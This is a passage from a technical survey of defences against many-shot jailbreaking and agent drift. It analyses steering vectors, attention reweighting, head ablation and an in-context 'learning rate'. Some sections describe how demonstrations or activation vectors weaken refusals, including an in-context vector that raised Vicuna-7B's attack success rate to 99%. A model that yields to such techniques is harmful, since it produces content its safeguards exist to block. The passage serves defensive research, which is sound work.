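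Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied ordinary steering strengths, using a simplified model for the theory and eleven language models for the experiments. As the strength increased, the probability that a reply expressed the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, as a constant shift in log-odds would predict. But any steering, in either direction, made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small strengths, this harm grows roughly with the square of the strength. The formula includes no such harm from adding demonstrations, so an attacker who keeps adding them is limited only by the length of the context window.

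Where in the text the vector is added also matters. Bigelow and colleagues applied it throughout the model's processing of the evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models read a record of coin flips and predict the next one. They took the average difference between activations for records with 75% and 25% heads, and added it only at the last few positions of a record. This changed the prediction about as much as real flips would have.

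After 16 new flips, Llama-3.1-8B retained at most 12% of the added effect and Qwen3-8B at most 24%. By comparison, they retained 42% and 43% of the effect of a real record. A neutral passage of the same length left the added effect in place, so the new evidence removed it. In Qwen3.8-27B, which uses a running summary instead of attention in three out of four layers, the added effect lasted at least as well as a real record's. A vector applied at every position remains a constant offset, as the formula assumes, but a brief intervention at the start of a conversation may wear off as soon as demonstrations arrive.

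The coin experiments also suggest that γ may not be a fixed property of a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, 16 new flips changed the prediction when they were on their own line, but had no effect when they continued the line of an existing 64-flip record. A value of γ fitted to demonstrations in one layout may therefore not apply to another.

Steering vectors may also be a poor tool for changing how much weight a model gives evidence. Li and colleagues tried to make a record of 8 flips as resistant to new evidence as a record of 64 by adding the difference between their activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the long record carried as much weight as 17 new flips, while the altered short record carried the weight of only 3 to 5. Resistance to later evidence isn't quite the same as a lower γ, but the failure suggests that a direction that makes the model learn less from given evidence may be hard to find.

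### Steering that depends on the context

Some newer methods vary their effect with the text the model is processing. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) keep the direction of the steering vector fixed but compute its strength from the current activation. Their method, CLAS, sets the strength to a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, using learned weights, and computes it separately at every layer and token. Learning the weights for each task required only ten prompts with example replies.

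On 11 tasks, CLAS raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 73.8% with a fixed steering strength to 83.6%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 65.1% to 86.5%. The gains were largest on tasks such as step-by-step reasoning. On refusing unsafe requests, the task closest to a jailbreak defence, CLAS did no better than the fixed strength (94.5% compared with 95.0%).

CLAS is no longer simply a shift of the prior. In one demonstration, it made one field of a structured reply positive and another negative, which a constant shift cannot do. It can even imitate a change in the evidence rate. Suppose the log-odds are −6 + √N and the strength depends on the log-odds themselves, which is possible if the learned weights line up with the behaviour's direction. An intervention that subtracts half of the log-odds, and then another 3, leaves

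½(−6 + √N) − 3 = −6 + ½√N

The prior is unchanged and γ has halved. In this simplified single-layer picture, CLAS can rescale the evidence or cancel it, but it cannot cap it, because the steering strength is a linear function of the activation. To cap the evidence, the strength would have to stay at zero until the evidence reached some level and then grow.

This is only a possibility, because Hsu and colleagues trained CLAS to produce behaviours and scored how well it did so, but did not measure how its effect changes with the number of demonstrations. It is also unclear how much CLAS relies on moving a recognisable concept. With a random direction in place of a meaningful one, it still scored 63.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 24.7% for a random direction at a fixed strength.

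*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) goes further from a fixed vector by adding small trained adjustments to the matrices that compute attention in every layer. The adjustments stay the same after training, but their effect on the attention score between two tokens depends on both tokens. They can therefore change how the model divides its attention across the prompt and, in principle, how much goes to the demonstrations. They also change what information the model carries forward from each token.

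MetaSteer uses the same adjustments for every concept, including concepts absent from the training data, and the model receives the desired concept along with the instruction. MetaSteer therefore seems to work partly by making the model respond more strongly to a stated concept, which would make it a mixture of behaviour steering and a learning intervention. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.55 on a concept-steering benchmark, compared with 1.32 for prompting alone.

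Jafari and colleagues compared the average change MetaSteer made to the activations with a standard steering vector for each of 150 concepts. The two were more similar for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for changes such as how an argument is framed. But a similar average direction does not show that the change is the same size for every prompt. Jafari and colleagues also found that MetaSteer can weaken refusals in some contexts when the requested concept is harmful, so greater responsiveness is not in itself a defence.

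Varying the number of demonstrations, as in the label example, would show whether each method shifts the prior or changes the evidence. A shift in the prior would move the log-odds by the same amount however many demonstrations there are, while the effect of a change to the evidence would depend on their number.

### Beliefs that rise and fall

Ordinary text is less consistent than the demonstrations in the persona tests, which all support the same persona. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model's beliefs change during a short story. After each sentence, Llama-3.1-8B rated how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was, from 0 to 10. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds a group of trapped creatures and rescues them. The happiness rating dropped when the boy fell, and the sadness rating rose when he found the creatures.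 At the rescue, happiness rose and sadness fell.

The researchers could also read these beliefs without asking the model. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a rating from the model's activations, on runs where the model saw only the story. On new stories, the probes' typical error for the emotions was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the model seems to track a story's mood even when nobody asks about it.

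Steering towards an emotion moved the model's ratings of that emotion throughout the story, but it also affected other emotions. For example, steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The closer two emotions were in a map of the model's ratings, the more steering towards one tended to raise the other (r = 0.65). The belief formula doesn't include this effect, because it covers only one behaviour and its absence. A vector that lowers the prior for one harmful behaviour may also change the priors for related behaviours, including useful ones.

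The formula also doesn't account for later computation correcting the change, which sometimes made steering fail. When the researchers used a probe's weights as the steering vector at a single layer, the probes detected the change there, but it vanished within a few layers. Steering across a span of layers overcame this. A vector made from the difference between average activations worked at a single layer and affected unrelated emotions less, but its largest effect on the target emotion was also smaller.

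A story has no simple γ, because its sentences differ in the strength and direction of their evidence. The same is true of an agent's record of its own actions, where a few steps may matter far more than hundreds of others. Tracking the agent's beliefs at each step would then be more informative than counting the steps, but probes that work on stories of about a dozen sentences may not work on a task that lasts for hours.

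## Attention to examples and reliance on the prompt

Tokens affect one another only through attention, so whatever a model learns from its demonstrations has to pass through attention heads. A defender who wants to weaken that learning could start with those heads.

### What demonstrations add to one head

Take one head at one position in the user's request, with a score sᵢ and a vector vᵢ for each position i it attends to. Let D be the sum of exp(sᵢ) over the demonstrations' tokens, and O the same sum over all other tokens. The head's output is

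u = (Σ over other tokens of exp(sᵢ)·vᵢ + Σ over demonstrations of exp(sᵢ)·vᵢ) / (O + D)

Without the demonstrations, the head would divide the first sum by O alone. Call that result u′. In the real output the first sum is divided by O + D, so it contributes u′ multiplied by w = O/(O + D), the share of attention left for the other tokens. This gives the identity of Xiong and colleagues,

u = w·u′ + r

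where r is the demonstrations' contribution (written d earlier). Splitting r further gives

u = w·u′ + (1 − w)·c

where c is what the head would output if it attended to nothing but the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues had already used this form to argue that in-context learning shifts a model's activations. A defender can therefore raise w, which makes the demonstrations count for less, or interfere with c, which is what the head takes from them.

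### Replaying the effect without the examples

Xiong and colleagues used the identity to test how much of a model's learning w and r can account for. They measured both for every head on prompts with eight demonstrations, averaged the values over 32 requests, and then set w and r to those averages on prompts with no demonstrations. They call the averages a Task Operator. Because w multiplies what the head computes for the new request, the effect varies with the request.

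They tried this on four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The eight tasks were translating words into French, forming plurals, three operations on sequences of letters (capitalising, reversing and removing duplicates) and three sets of maths and science questions. Without demonstrations, Qwen3-8B never reversed a sequence correctly. It succeeded 60% of the time with the operator and 67% with eight real demonstrations. On school maths problems, its accuracy was 59% without help, 79% with the operator and 91% with demonstrations. Where real demonstrations helped little or not at all, the operator mostly didn't help either, which suggests that it reproduces the effect of demonstrations rather than just improving performance in general.

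Simple tasks needed both parts of the operator, the scaling by w and the added contribution. When the researchers applied the full operator only to the fixed words of the prompt, such as "Output:", Qwen3-4B translated 67% of words correctly. With either part alone, it translated none correctly. But on the school maths problems, scaling alone did as well as both parts together.

The important sites (a site is one token position in one layer) are few and differ by task. Keeping only the most important 1% reduced accuracy to nearly zero for almost every model and letter task, while keeping 20% restored nearly all of it for capitalising and reversing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the important sites for capitalising were mostly at the fixed words of the prompt. Those for reversing also included the input letters, and those for removing duplicates were mostly at the output, in the middle layers. A defender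 who chooses sites by studying one kind of demonstration may therefore choose the wrong ones for another.

The values at those sites are at least predictable. When Xiong and colleagues measured w with two separate sets of eight demonstrations for the same task, the two sets of values correlated above 0.96 for every model and task they checked. So a defender could learn the normal level of w for a task without knowing which examples a user will supply.

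### Turning the attention down

The identity suggests a simple dial. Subtracting a number δ from every demonstration's score divides D by e^δ, so that

w = O / (O + D/e^δ)

The table below shows what this does in an invented case. All demonstrations are alike, their scores don't change as more are added, and w is 0.2 when there are 100 of them.

| Demonstrations | w with no change | w with δ = ln 4 | w with a floor of 0.5 |
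|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1,600 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

With 100 demonstrations, subtracting δ = ln 4 raises w from 0.2 to 0.5, but with 400 the same subtraction leaves w at 0.2. A fixed δ multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs by e^δ, much as a lower K does in the Bayesian scaling law. A floor on w holds as demonstrations are added, but δ has to grow with the logarithm of their number. For a floor of 0.5, it rises from ln 4 at 100 demonstrations to ln 16 at 400.

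But real heads may not follow the second column. Gao and Gao fitted a softmax formula to each head's attention on prompts with 12 demonstrations, then used it to predict the attention on prompts with 18. For more than nine in ten heads, the formula overestimated the attention to examples that matched the request. Each head's total attention to these examples barely changed. One head gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine, so nearly the same share was split among more labels. The heads also gave a fixed share to the first token of the prompt, about a third in the sharpest heads of Qwen3-4B. This token is an attention sink, meaning it receives attention not used elsewhere.

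If that pattern held for hundreds of demonstrations, w would level off by itself and a fixed δ would last much longer than the table suggests. Xiong and colleagues instead believe that w approaches zero in long prompts, and they use this to explain why operators taken from prompts with many demonstrations worked less well on two of the letter tasks. Eighteen short sentences make a much shorter prompt than a many-shot attack does, and measuring w in prompts of that length could settle the disagreement.

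Even a perfect floor on w would not stop a model from learning from more examples. Xiong and colleagues tested a variant of their operator that holds w near its level for eight demonstrations while taking c from longer prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at removing duplicates rose from 28% with eight demonstrations to 52% with 64. Its accuracy at reversing rose to 62% with 16 demonstrations, then fell to 43% with 64. More examples can evidently supply a better c even when their share of attention stays the same.

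This helps useful learning, but harmful demonstrations might also keep improving c, which would weaken the defence. A floor does limit how far the demonstrations can move any one head's output, since c is an average and can't be longer than the longest vector being averaged. But the corresponding cap on the total evidence may be far too high to prevent the behaviour.

Another problem is that lower layers may already have copied information from the demonstrations into the request's tokens. Gao and Gao found a clear case in Qwen3-4B, where heads in layers 20 to 23 write a signal into the final token indicating that some label has appeared more than once. Most of the heads that look up the matching labels are in higher layers, so cutting their attention to the demonstrations would leave the earlier signal in place. The dial therefore has to act from the lowest layer up. Because the information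 that gets through accumulates across layers, setting w to 0.5 everywhere does not halve the evidence.

Adjusting attention to demonstrations also requires knowing which tokens are demonstrations. This is obvious in an experiment but harder to determine in a real prompt. An attacker's invented dialogue may be in the same long message as the request, and an agent's record of past actions is both the source of drift and something the agent needs to read. Methods that instead raise attention to an agent's instructions avoid this problem, but because attention weights add up to one, they still lower attention to other tokens.

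### Replacing examples with a vector

Several methods remove the demonstrations from the prompt and reproduce their effect by other means, at a strength the user can set. Their main purpose was to shorten prompts, but they also show defenders how much useful learning remains when something simpler replaces the examples.

The in-context vectors of Liu and colleagues are the simplest. Each vector is the main direction in which the final activations for the demonstrations' inputs and desired outputs differ, and a number λ sets its strength. A vector made from five pairs of offensive and inoffensive sentences lowered the share of toxic paraphrases from Falcon-7B, an open model, from 80% with no examples to 35%. Putting the same five pairs in the prompt lowered it only to 73%. However, the paraphrases made with the vector lost some meaning. Their score for word overlap with reference paraphrases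 was 66, compared with 74 with the examples in the prompt, and it fell further as λ rose.

Increasing a vector's strength can also make harmful behaviour more common. Liu and colleagues made a vector from five examples of compliance with harmful requests and applied it to Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The attack success rate was 50% at a strength (λ) of 0.1 and 99% at 0.2, compared with 44% for examples in the prompt. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, though they also checked that the replies made sense. The attack requires access to the model's activations, so it doesn't threaten models that users can reach only through a chat window. The results show that a strong enough vector can produce a behaviour much more often than examples in the prompt do.

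In-context vectors do much worse when the answer depends on the details of the input. Xiong and colleagues compared them with their own operator and with function vectors, which add together the average outputs of a few important heads. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | No demonstrations | In-context vector | Function vector | Task Operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
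| Translating words | 2% | 2% | 64% | 72% | 71% |
| Forming plurals | 11% | 10% | 63% | 81% | 83% |
| Capitalising letters | 0% | 0% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing letters | 0% | 0% | 6% | 52% | 48% |
| Removing duplicates | 0% | 0% | 2% | 28% | 38% |
| School maths | 38% | 40% | 42% | 76% | 80% |

The in-context vector had almost no effect on any of these tasks, and adjusting λ for the translation and plural tasks did not help. The function vector could encode an instruction like "translate", but not an operation that depends on every letter of the input. A fixed vector can store what kind of answer to give, but it seems much less able to store a procedure.

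In *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026) let the added effect depend on the input. They ran the same questions and answers through a model with and without a set of demonstrations, and recorded how the demonstrations changed the attention output in each layer. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts this change from what the attention heads compute without the demonstrations, and merged it into the model's weights. A single factor scales the whole correction, and setting it to zero leaves the model unchanged.

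Over 12 classification benchmarks, this gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct an average accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 78.6% with real demonstrations and 73.5% with none. Gemma-2-27B averaged 87.3%, compared with 87.9% with real demonstrations and 82.2% with none. In-context vectors scored 74.5% on Llama, one point above using no demonstrations, and 82.2% on Gemma, the same as using none.

Changing the factor in this method comes close to adjusting what a model has learned, but only for one fixed set of examples. Once merged, the correction applies to every prompt, so by the definitions used here it is a flexible form of behaviour steering. Woo and colleagues did not try to cancel the effect of any demonstrations. To use the correction against an attack, a defender would have to fit it to harmful demonstrations in advance, reverse its sign, and hope that it cancelled the effect of the different demonstrations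 used in the attack.

### Redirecting attention

In-Context Routing changes the attention scores themselves, which brings it closer to the dial. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Implicit In-Context Learning with Attention Routing*, started from the fact that each score compares two vectors, a query from the current token and a key from an earlier one. They collected these vectors from the last token of prompts with demonstrations, covering five datasets, and found the eight main directions in which each kind varied. A small trained network, the router, then reads each new request and decides how strongly to use each direction. The change to the scores is

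ΔA = (Q·U_q) · diag(a) · (K·U_k)ᵀ

Here the rows of Q and K are the current prompt's queries and keys, U_q and U_k hold the main directions, and a holds the router's weights. This K is not the Bayesian coefficient. The router also sets how much of this change each head receives, and the method acts only in the last third of the layers. The correction differs for every pair of tokens, whereas δ lowers every demonstration's score by the same amount.

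Without demonstrations in the prompt, routing raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy across 12 datasets from 50.5% to 59.9%, below the 66.8% the model reached with demonstrations. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 71.3% to 80.2%, above the 77.5% that model reached with demonstrations. For the seven datasets the router had not trained on, the demonstrations came from other tasks, which makes them easier to outperform. Routing did not lower either model's accuracy on any dataset, compared with using neither routing nor demonstrations.

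Despite these averages, routing did much worse than demonstrations on some tasks. On commonsense questions, demonstrations raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 22% to 58%, while routing raised it only to 25%. Routing also needs a lot of data. Li and colleagues trained the router on 25,000 requests. When Xiong and colleagues trained one on 8 to 128 examples, Qwen3-4B translated at most 6% of words correctly.

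The choice of directions mattered most on unfamiliar tasks. Replacing the main directions with random ones lowered average accuracy from 67.7% to 63.9% on the training datasets, and from 57.3% to 48.1% on other, fairly similar datasets. The router's selectivity mattered even on familiar tasks. When the researchers spread its weights evenly over all eight directions, accuracy on classifying news articles fell from 87% to 68%, almost as low as without routing.

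Changes to attention scores can therefore imitate the effect of demonstrations, and they can carry over to new tasks, as the title of the paper's later version, *Train Once, Reuse Everywhere*, emphasizes. But limiting the influence of demonstrations already in the prompt is a different problem. The router's correction depends on the request, not on how many demonstrations surround it, and its training doesn't reward it for reducing their influence. A much more direct test of the idea would be to train a router on prompts full of demonstrations, with a penalty for following harmful ones.

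### Removing heads

A cruder approach is to disable the attention heads that do the learning, which requires identifying them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed induction heads as one candidate. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, so it can continue a repeated pattern. The other candidate is function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact description of the task.

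Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored induction heads on random sequences of tokens repeated twice. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the labels in a prompt so that the demonstrations gave no information about the task, then replaced one head's output with its average over correctly labeled prompts. If the correct answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task. The top 2% of heads of each kind hardly overlapped, and seven of the models had no head in both groups.

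Yin and Steinhardt then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy sharply, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy somewhat, but most of the loss came from heads that also scored highly as function-vector heads. When they kept those heads and removed only other induction heads, models with over a billion parameters lost no more accuracy than from removing random heads.

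The earlier evidence for induction heads came from a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure the result reverses, and induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as the models grew.

This matters for choosing a defence, because a many-shot attack looks like the first kind of test, with a long series of worked examples, while an agent's record of its own actions looks more like a long text. Removing function-vector heads might therefore protect against the attack but do little about drift. That is a guess, because Yin and Steinhardt tested neither the attack nor drift. All 19 of their tasks were harmless, so the accuracy lost when they removed the heads was useful learning. There is no sign that harmful demonstrations rely on separate heads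 that a defender could remove alone.

In the earlier work, removing most other heads appeared to *increase* in-context learning, because the damage made the model worse at ordinary prediction and so left more for the context to improve. Any score that subtracts performance with little context from performance with a lot can mislead in the same way, so a defence that damages the model might appear to have changed its in-context learning.

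No single attention head seems responsible for making the model follow its examples. Gao and Gao measured each head by how much its removal changed the log-odds of the correct label over the wrong one. Among the heads that look up matching labels in Qwen3-4B, removing any single one changed the log-odds by at most 0.09. Removing twenty of them together lowered the log-odds by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers did not lower them. Gao and Gao also found two dozen heads that make the model less likely to predict whichever label came last. Removing those raised the log-odds of the correct label by 1.39, but left the model biased towards the most recent label. A defender who disabled heads without knowing their roles could easily make a model follow its examples more.

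The signal for repeated labels may be a more promising target. When no label repeats, the look-up heads put most of their attention on the sink and copy nothing in particular. A repeated label triggers the signal, which lowers the sink's score, and the heads start to attend to the labels. Adding this signal to prompts without repeats multiplied three heads' attention to matching labels, relative to the sink, by factors of 6 to 38. The signal is a single direction that changes how much the model draws on its examples, so adding it is closer to intervening on learning than to pushing the model towards a particular answer.

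Gao and Gao added the signal where it was missing, but did not try subtracting it as a protection. Removing the sixteen heads that detect repeats moved the signal only about halfway to its level in prompts without repeats. The gate is also much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which still answered with one of the labels in 67% of prompts where no label repeated, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. A harmful dialogue has long, varied answers instead of a repeated label, so this signal may not arise there.

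### A direction for trusting the context

Some researchers have looked for a single setting that determines whether a model relies on its prompt in a knowledge conflict, where the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. For example, if a prompt states that Paris is in England and then asks where Paris is, the model can answer from the prompt or from memory. Earlier work had looked for attention heads that promote each answer, but intervening on those heads often gave only limited control in both directions.

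Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the point at which a model selects between an answer in its prompt and one from memory. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions with a misleading passage and an instruction either to follow the passage or to ignore it. They scored the model by pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the passage's answer when told to follow the passage and the remembered answer when told to ignore it.

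To find where the decision happens, they took two prompts that differed only in this instruction and copied the outputs of attention at the last token from one to the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. They then looked for a single direction in the activation after layer 16 that would do the same. Starting from a candidate direction, they exchanged only the part of the activation that lies along it and adjusted the direction until the exchange made the model give the other prompt's answer. Once they had it, they could drop the instruction and set the value by hand:

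new h = h − (q·h)·q + z·q

Here h is the activation, q is the unit-length direction, and z is the chosen value. They used z = 6 to make the model follow the passage and z = −6 to make it answer from memory.

The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83% with the value set by hand and no instruction in the prompt, and 95% with the written instruction and no steering. The same direction also gave 73% on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never trained on the task and did much worse with only the written instruction. The same procedure found working directions in Gemma-2-9B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Across versions of Llama, models that were better at the task also separated the two instructions more widely along this direction (r = 0.91).

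This formula replaces the existing value along the direction with z, so that value is the same after layer 16 however much text came before. A steering vector instead adds a fixed amount, which a longer prompt can outweigh. The prompt can still affect the output through every other direction, and the later layers attend to it again. In Llama, the answer from the passage seems to enter only around layer 24.

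The published results support the reading that z sets only which of two answers a model gives, not how fast it learns from its prompt. Minder and colleagues report steering at two values, with one passage per question, and score only the final answer. If z set a learning rate, it would scale the effect of each additional piece of evidence.

One of their results also counts against a general rate. Without demonstrations, the base Llama-3.1-8B, which has no instruction training, had a pair accuracy of 0% even with steering. With ten demonstrations in the prompt, steering raised its pair accuracy above its score with written instructions. Pair accuracy requires correct answers at both settings, so at z = −6 the model must still have been using the demonstrations to work out how to answer, while disregarding the passage. The direction seems to affect which source the model uses for a fact and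 leave much of its other learning from the prompt intact. This is useful in ordinary use, since a model set to distrust a document could still pick up a format from examples. But it may be a weakness against a many-shot attack, which teaches the model a way of responding rather than a false fact.

Minder and colleagues mention jailbreaks as a case where a model should rely less on its context, but they tested facts and simple arithmetic, not refusals. Their models followed the context better when they could copy an answer directly from it than when they had to reason from it. Many-shot jailbreaking can work on topics that its examples don't cover, where the model has no answer to copy.

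Varying the number of harmful demonstrations at several values of z would show whether this direction shifts the prior for compliance, changes the rate of learning, or does not affect refusals.

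## Whether learning from a prompt has a learning rate

The evidence rate γ comes from fitting a curve to a model's answers, so a defender can't tell from it what to change inside the model. Ordinary training has a number with a similar role, the learning rate, which engineers set by hand. If in-context learning also had a learning rate, lowering it would be the most direct learning intervention available.

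### What would count as a learning rate

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's weights θ in small steps. The loss L measures how wrong the outputs are, and its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step goes the opposite way:

new θ = θ − η·∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose a network has one weight, θ, which starts at 0, and the loss is ½(θ − 4)². The gradient at 0 is −4, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.4, and the next step moves it to 0.76. A rate of 0.05 moves it to 0.2 and then 0.39, and a rate of 0 leaves it at 0.

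In training, the learning rate scales the effect of every example, whatever it teaches, and does not change the starting point. An in-context learning rate would have to do the same for demonstrations, and changing it would have to change how fast the model learns from its prompt.

The weights stay fixed during in-context learning, so there is no learning rate η in the literal sense. Researchers also use the term to mean a number in an equation that gives the same output as the model, a quantity estimated from the model's choices or activations, or, in some newer architectures, a number that the model multiplies its updates by. So far, only the last of these clearly passes the test.

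### Context as a change to the weights

After attention, each transformer layer passes the result through a small network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that adding text to the prompt has the same effect on this network's output as leaving the text out and changing W.

Let a₀ be the attention output at one token without the demonstrations, and a₁ the output with them. The smallest change to W that replaces the demonstrations is

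ΔW = W(a₁ − a₀)·a₀ᵀ / ‖a₀‖²

where ‖a₀‖ is the length of a₀. Applying the changed matrix to a₀ gives W·a₀ + W(a₁ − a₀) = W·a₁, exactly what the layer computes with the demonstrations in place. The change has rank one, which means that it responds to a single direction in its input and adds a single direction to its output. For example, suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, a₀ is (2, 0) and a₁ is (2, 1). Then ΔW adds half of the first entry to the second, which turns (2, 0) into (2, 1).

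The proof requires little beyond a nonzero vector a₀, and the layer can mix in its context by attention or any other means. The simple formula ignores skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A longer version covers them but requires a second change, which is to add a vector much like a steering vector.

Real fine-tuning changes the weights once for all later inputs, whereas ΔW depends on a₀ and so differs from token to token. In the example, the same ΔW has no effect on a token whose a₀ is (0, 3). Dherin and colleagues approximated a context's effect with one fixed weight change, fitted to up to 100 queries, but their model was a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

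As the context grows one token at a time, each new token changes ΔW slightly. Dherin and colleagues write each change as a gradient step with a learning rate of 1/‖a₀‖². They also point out that this is a matter of algebra, since one can write any series of changes as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss.

This learning rate cancels out, so it doesn't affect the model's output. Doubling the length of a₀ while keeping a₁ − a₀ the same would cut the rate to a quarter, but the demonstrations would still add exactly W(a₁ − a₀) to the result. To weaken their effect, a defender would have to shrink a₁ − a₀, which is what reducing attention to the demonstrations does.

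The equivalence also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. It therefore can't distinguish between learning from harmful dialogue and whatever happened in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where long passages of nonsense weakened refusals.

The learning rate is real in one special case. Linear attention uses the attention scores directly as weights, without the exponentials or the division that makes the weights add up to one. If its weight matrices are chosen for the purpose, a linear attention layer performs one exact step of gradient descent on a regression problem, adding up the gradients from all the examples in the prompt. The learning rate η is a factor in the matrix that computes the attention keys, and doubling η doubles the step. This shows that a model can contain an in-context learning rate, but not that trained language models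 do.

The experiments are more suggestive. In transformers trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues compared the implied changes to W with fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. The implied changes also shrank towards zero as the context grew, similar to how each further demonstration counts for less in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. But enough examples determine the answer to a regression problem, and it's unclear whether a harmful dialogue resembles such a problem.

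### Harmful examples as harmful fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues apply this idea to many-shot jailbreaking. They argue that reading N harmful demonstrations acts like fine-tuning the model on those N examples, and that this explains why the attack gets stronger as N grows.

For fine-tuning, they add up the gradients gᵢ from the individual demonstrations:

new θ = θ − η·Σ gᵢ

For the activation at the harmful request, they use a different formula, in which J converts a small change in the weights into a change in the activation:

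change in activation ≈ −(η/N)·Σ J·gᵢ

The second formula divides by N, so it averages the demonstrations instead of adding them up. If each demonstration alone would move the activation by one unit, 256 demonstrations would move it by 256 units under the sum but by only one unit under the average. More demonstrations would make the direction of the average more reliable, because differences between examples cancel out, but they wouldn't move the activation any further. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why the attack grows stronger. Letting η rise in proportion to N would fix this, but then the growth would be an assumption.

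There is also a gap earlier in the argument. The formula for the activation gives the effect of a gradient step on the harmful examples, but it assumes that step rather than deriving it from the prompt. For the derivation, Chen and colleagues rely on the result of Dherin and colleagues. That result gives a change to the weights, but outside the special case it gives no reason for the change to match the gradient of a training loss. The approximation also assumes that the change is small, which is doubtful when the demonstrations turn a refusal into compliance.

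Chen and colleagues' measurement of activations drifting towards the harmless side is stronger than the derivation. In both models tested, the activations moved further towards that side as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, a movement they call "monotonic and near-linear".

This looks like accumulation, so it counts against the paper's own averaged formula. But it covers only the first 16 demonstrations, while the paper's attacks use 32 to 256. A straight line over that range fits three possibilities: the evidence grows without slowing, it is gradually discounted, or it reaches a cap later. Only measurements with more demonstrations could distinguish them.

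### A gradient step turned into a steering vector

The averaged formula does accurately describe one method, *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026), because the method computes it. *COLD-Steer* takes a set of labelled examples, calculates how one gradient step on them would change the activation for a new prompt, and adds that change to the activation without updating the weights.

Sharma and Trivedi's more accurate version, COLD-FD, runs the new prompt through the model twice, once with the original weights and once with the weights moved a tiny distance along the gradient. It then scales up the difference between the two activations. COLD-Kernel, which needs less compute, averages the gradients of the loss with respect to the activations, which gives the same vector for every prompt. Sharma and Trivedi show that the usual steering vector, the difference between average activations, is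 a special case of COLD-Kernel for one loss.

They tested both versions on Panickssery and colleagues' seven behaviours, which include refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. The model had to prefer the answer that showed the behaviour, and the steering came from 50 pairs of desired and undesired answers. These are the accuracies averaged over the seven behaviours:

| Model | No steering | Difference of averages | COLD-Kernel | COLD-FD |
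|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 62% | 72% | 63% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B, no chat training | 55% | 53% | 55% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49% | 53% | 49% | 93% |

COLD-FD raised the Llama chat model's preference for refusing from 62% to 98%, while putting ten examples in the prompt gave 72%. But COLD-FD lowered the same model's accuracy from 76% to 60% on choosing small immediate rewards over larger later ones.

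The gains were much smaller when the models wrote their own replies. A judge model scored the Llama chat model's replies for refusal at 4.9 out of 10 both with and without COLD-FD, and the hallucination score rose only from 3.0 to 3.3. Sharma and Trivedi suggest that multiple-choice examples do not guide free writing well. On a test of matching the opinions of different demographic groups, COLD-Kernel did best and COLD-FD was largely ineffective, but Sharma and Trivedi could not identify why.

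COLD-Steer is hard to classify because η has two roles in it. It is a learning rate for the supplied examples, since doubling it doubles what the model learns from them, but a steering strength for the text in the prompt. A defender who used refusal examples would push the model towards refusal without reducing what it learns from an attacker's demonstrations. By the definitions used here, that is behaviour steering. The classification is less certain for COLD-FD, because its push depends on the prompt and could grow or shrink as harmful demonstrations are added. Sharma and Trivedi did not vary the number of demonstrations in the prompt.

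They did vary the number of examples used to compute the step. In the Llama model without chat training, accuracy stayed largely flat for most behaviours as examples were added, as one would expect from an average. In many-shot attacks, which put harmful demonstrations in the prompt, success often still rises after hundreds of demonstrations. The behaviours and models differ, so this isn't a direct test, but it is further reason to doubt that a many-shot attack works like one averaged gradient step.

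### A bound that depends on averaging

Averaging would help a defender, because an average can't grow without limit. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) uses this limit to bound how far a prompt can move a model.

They studied prompts that list several earlier answers to the same question, each with a score, and ask for a better one. They constructed an attention layer that moves the model's activation by

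Δh = (η/N)·Σ rᵢ·yᵢ

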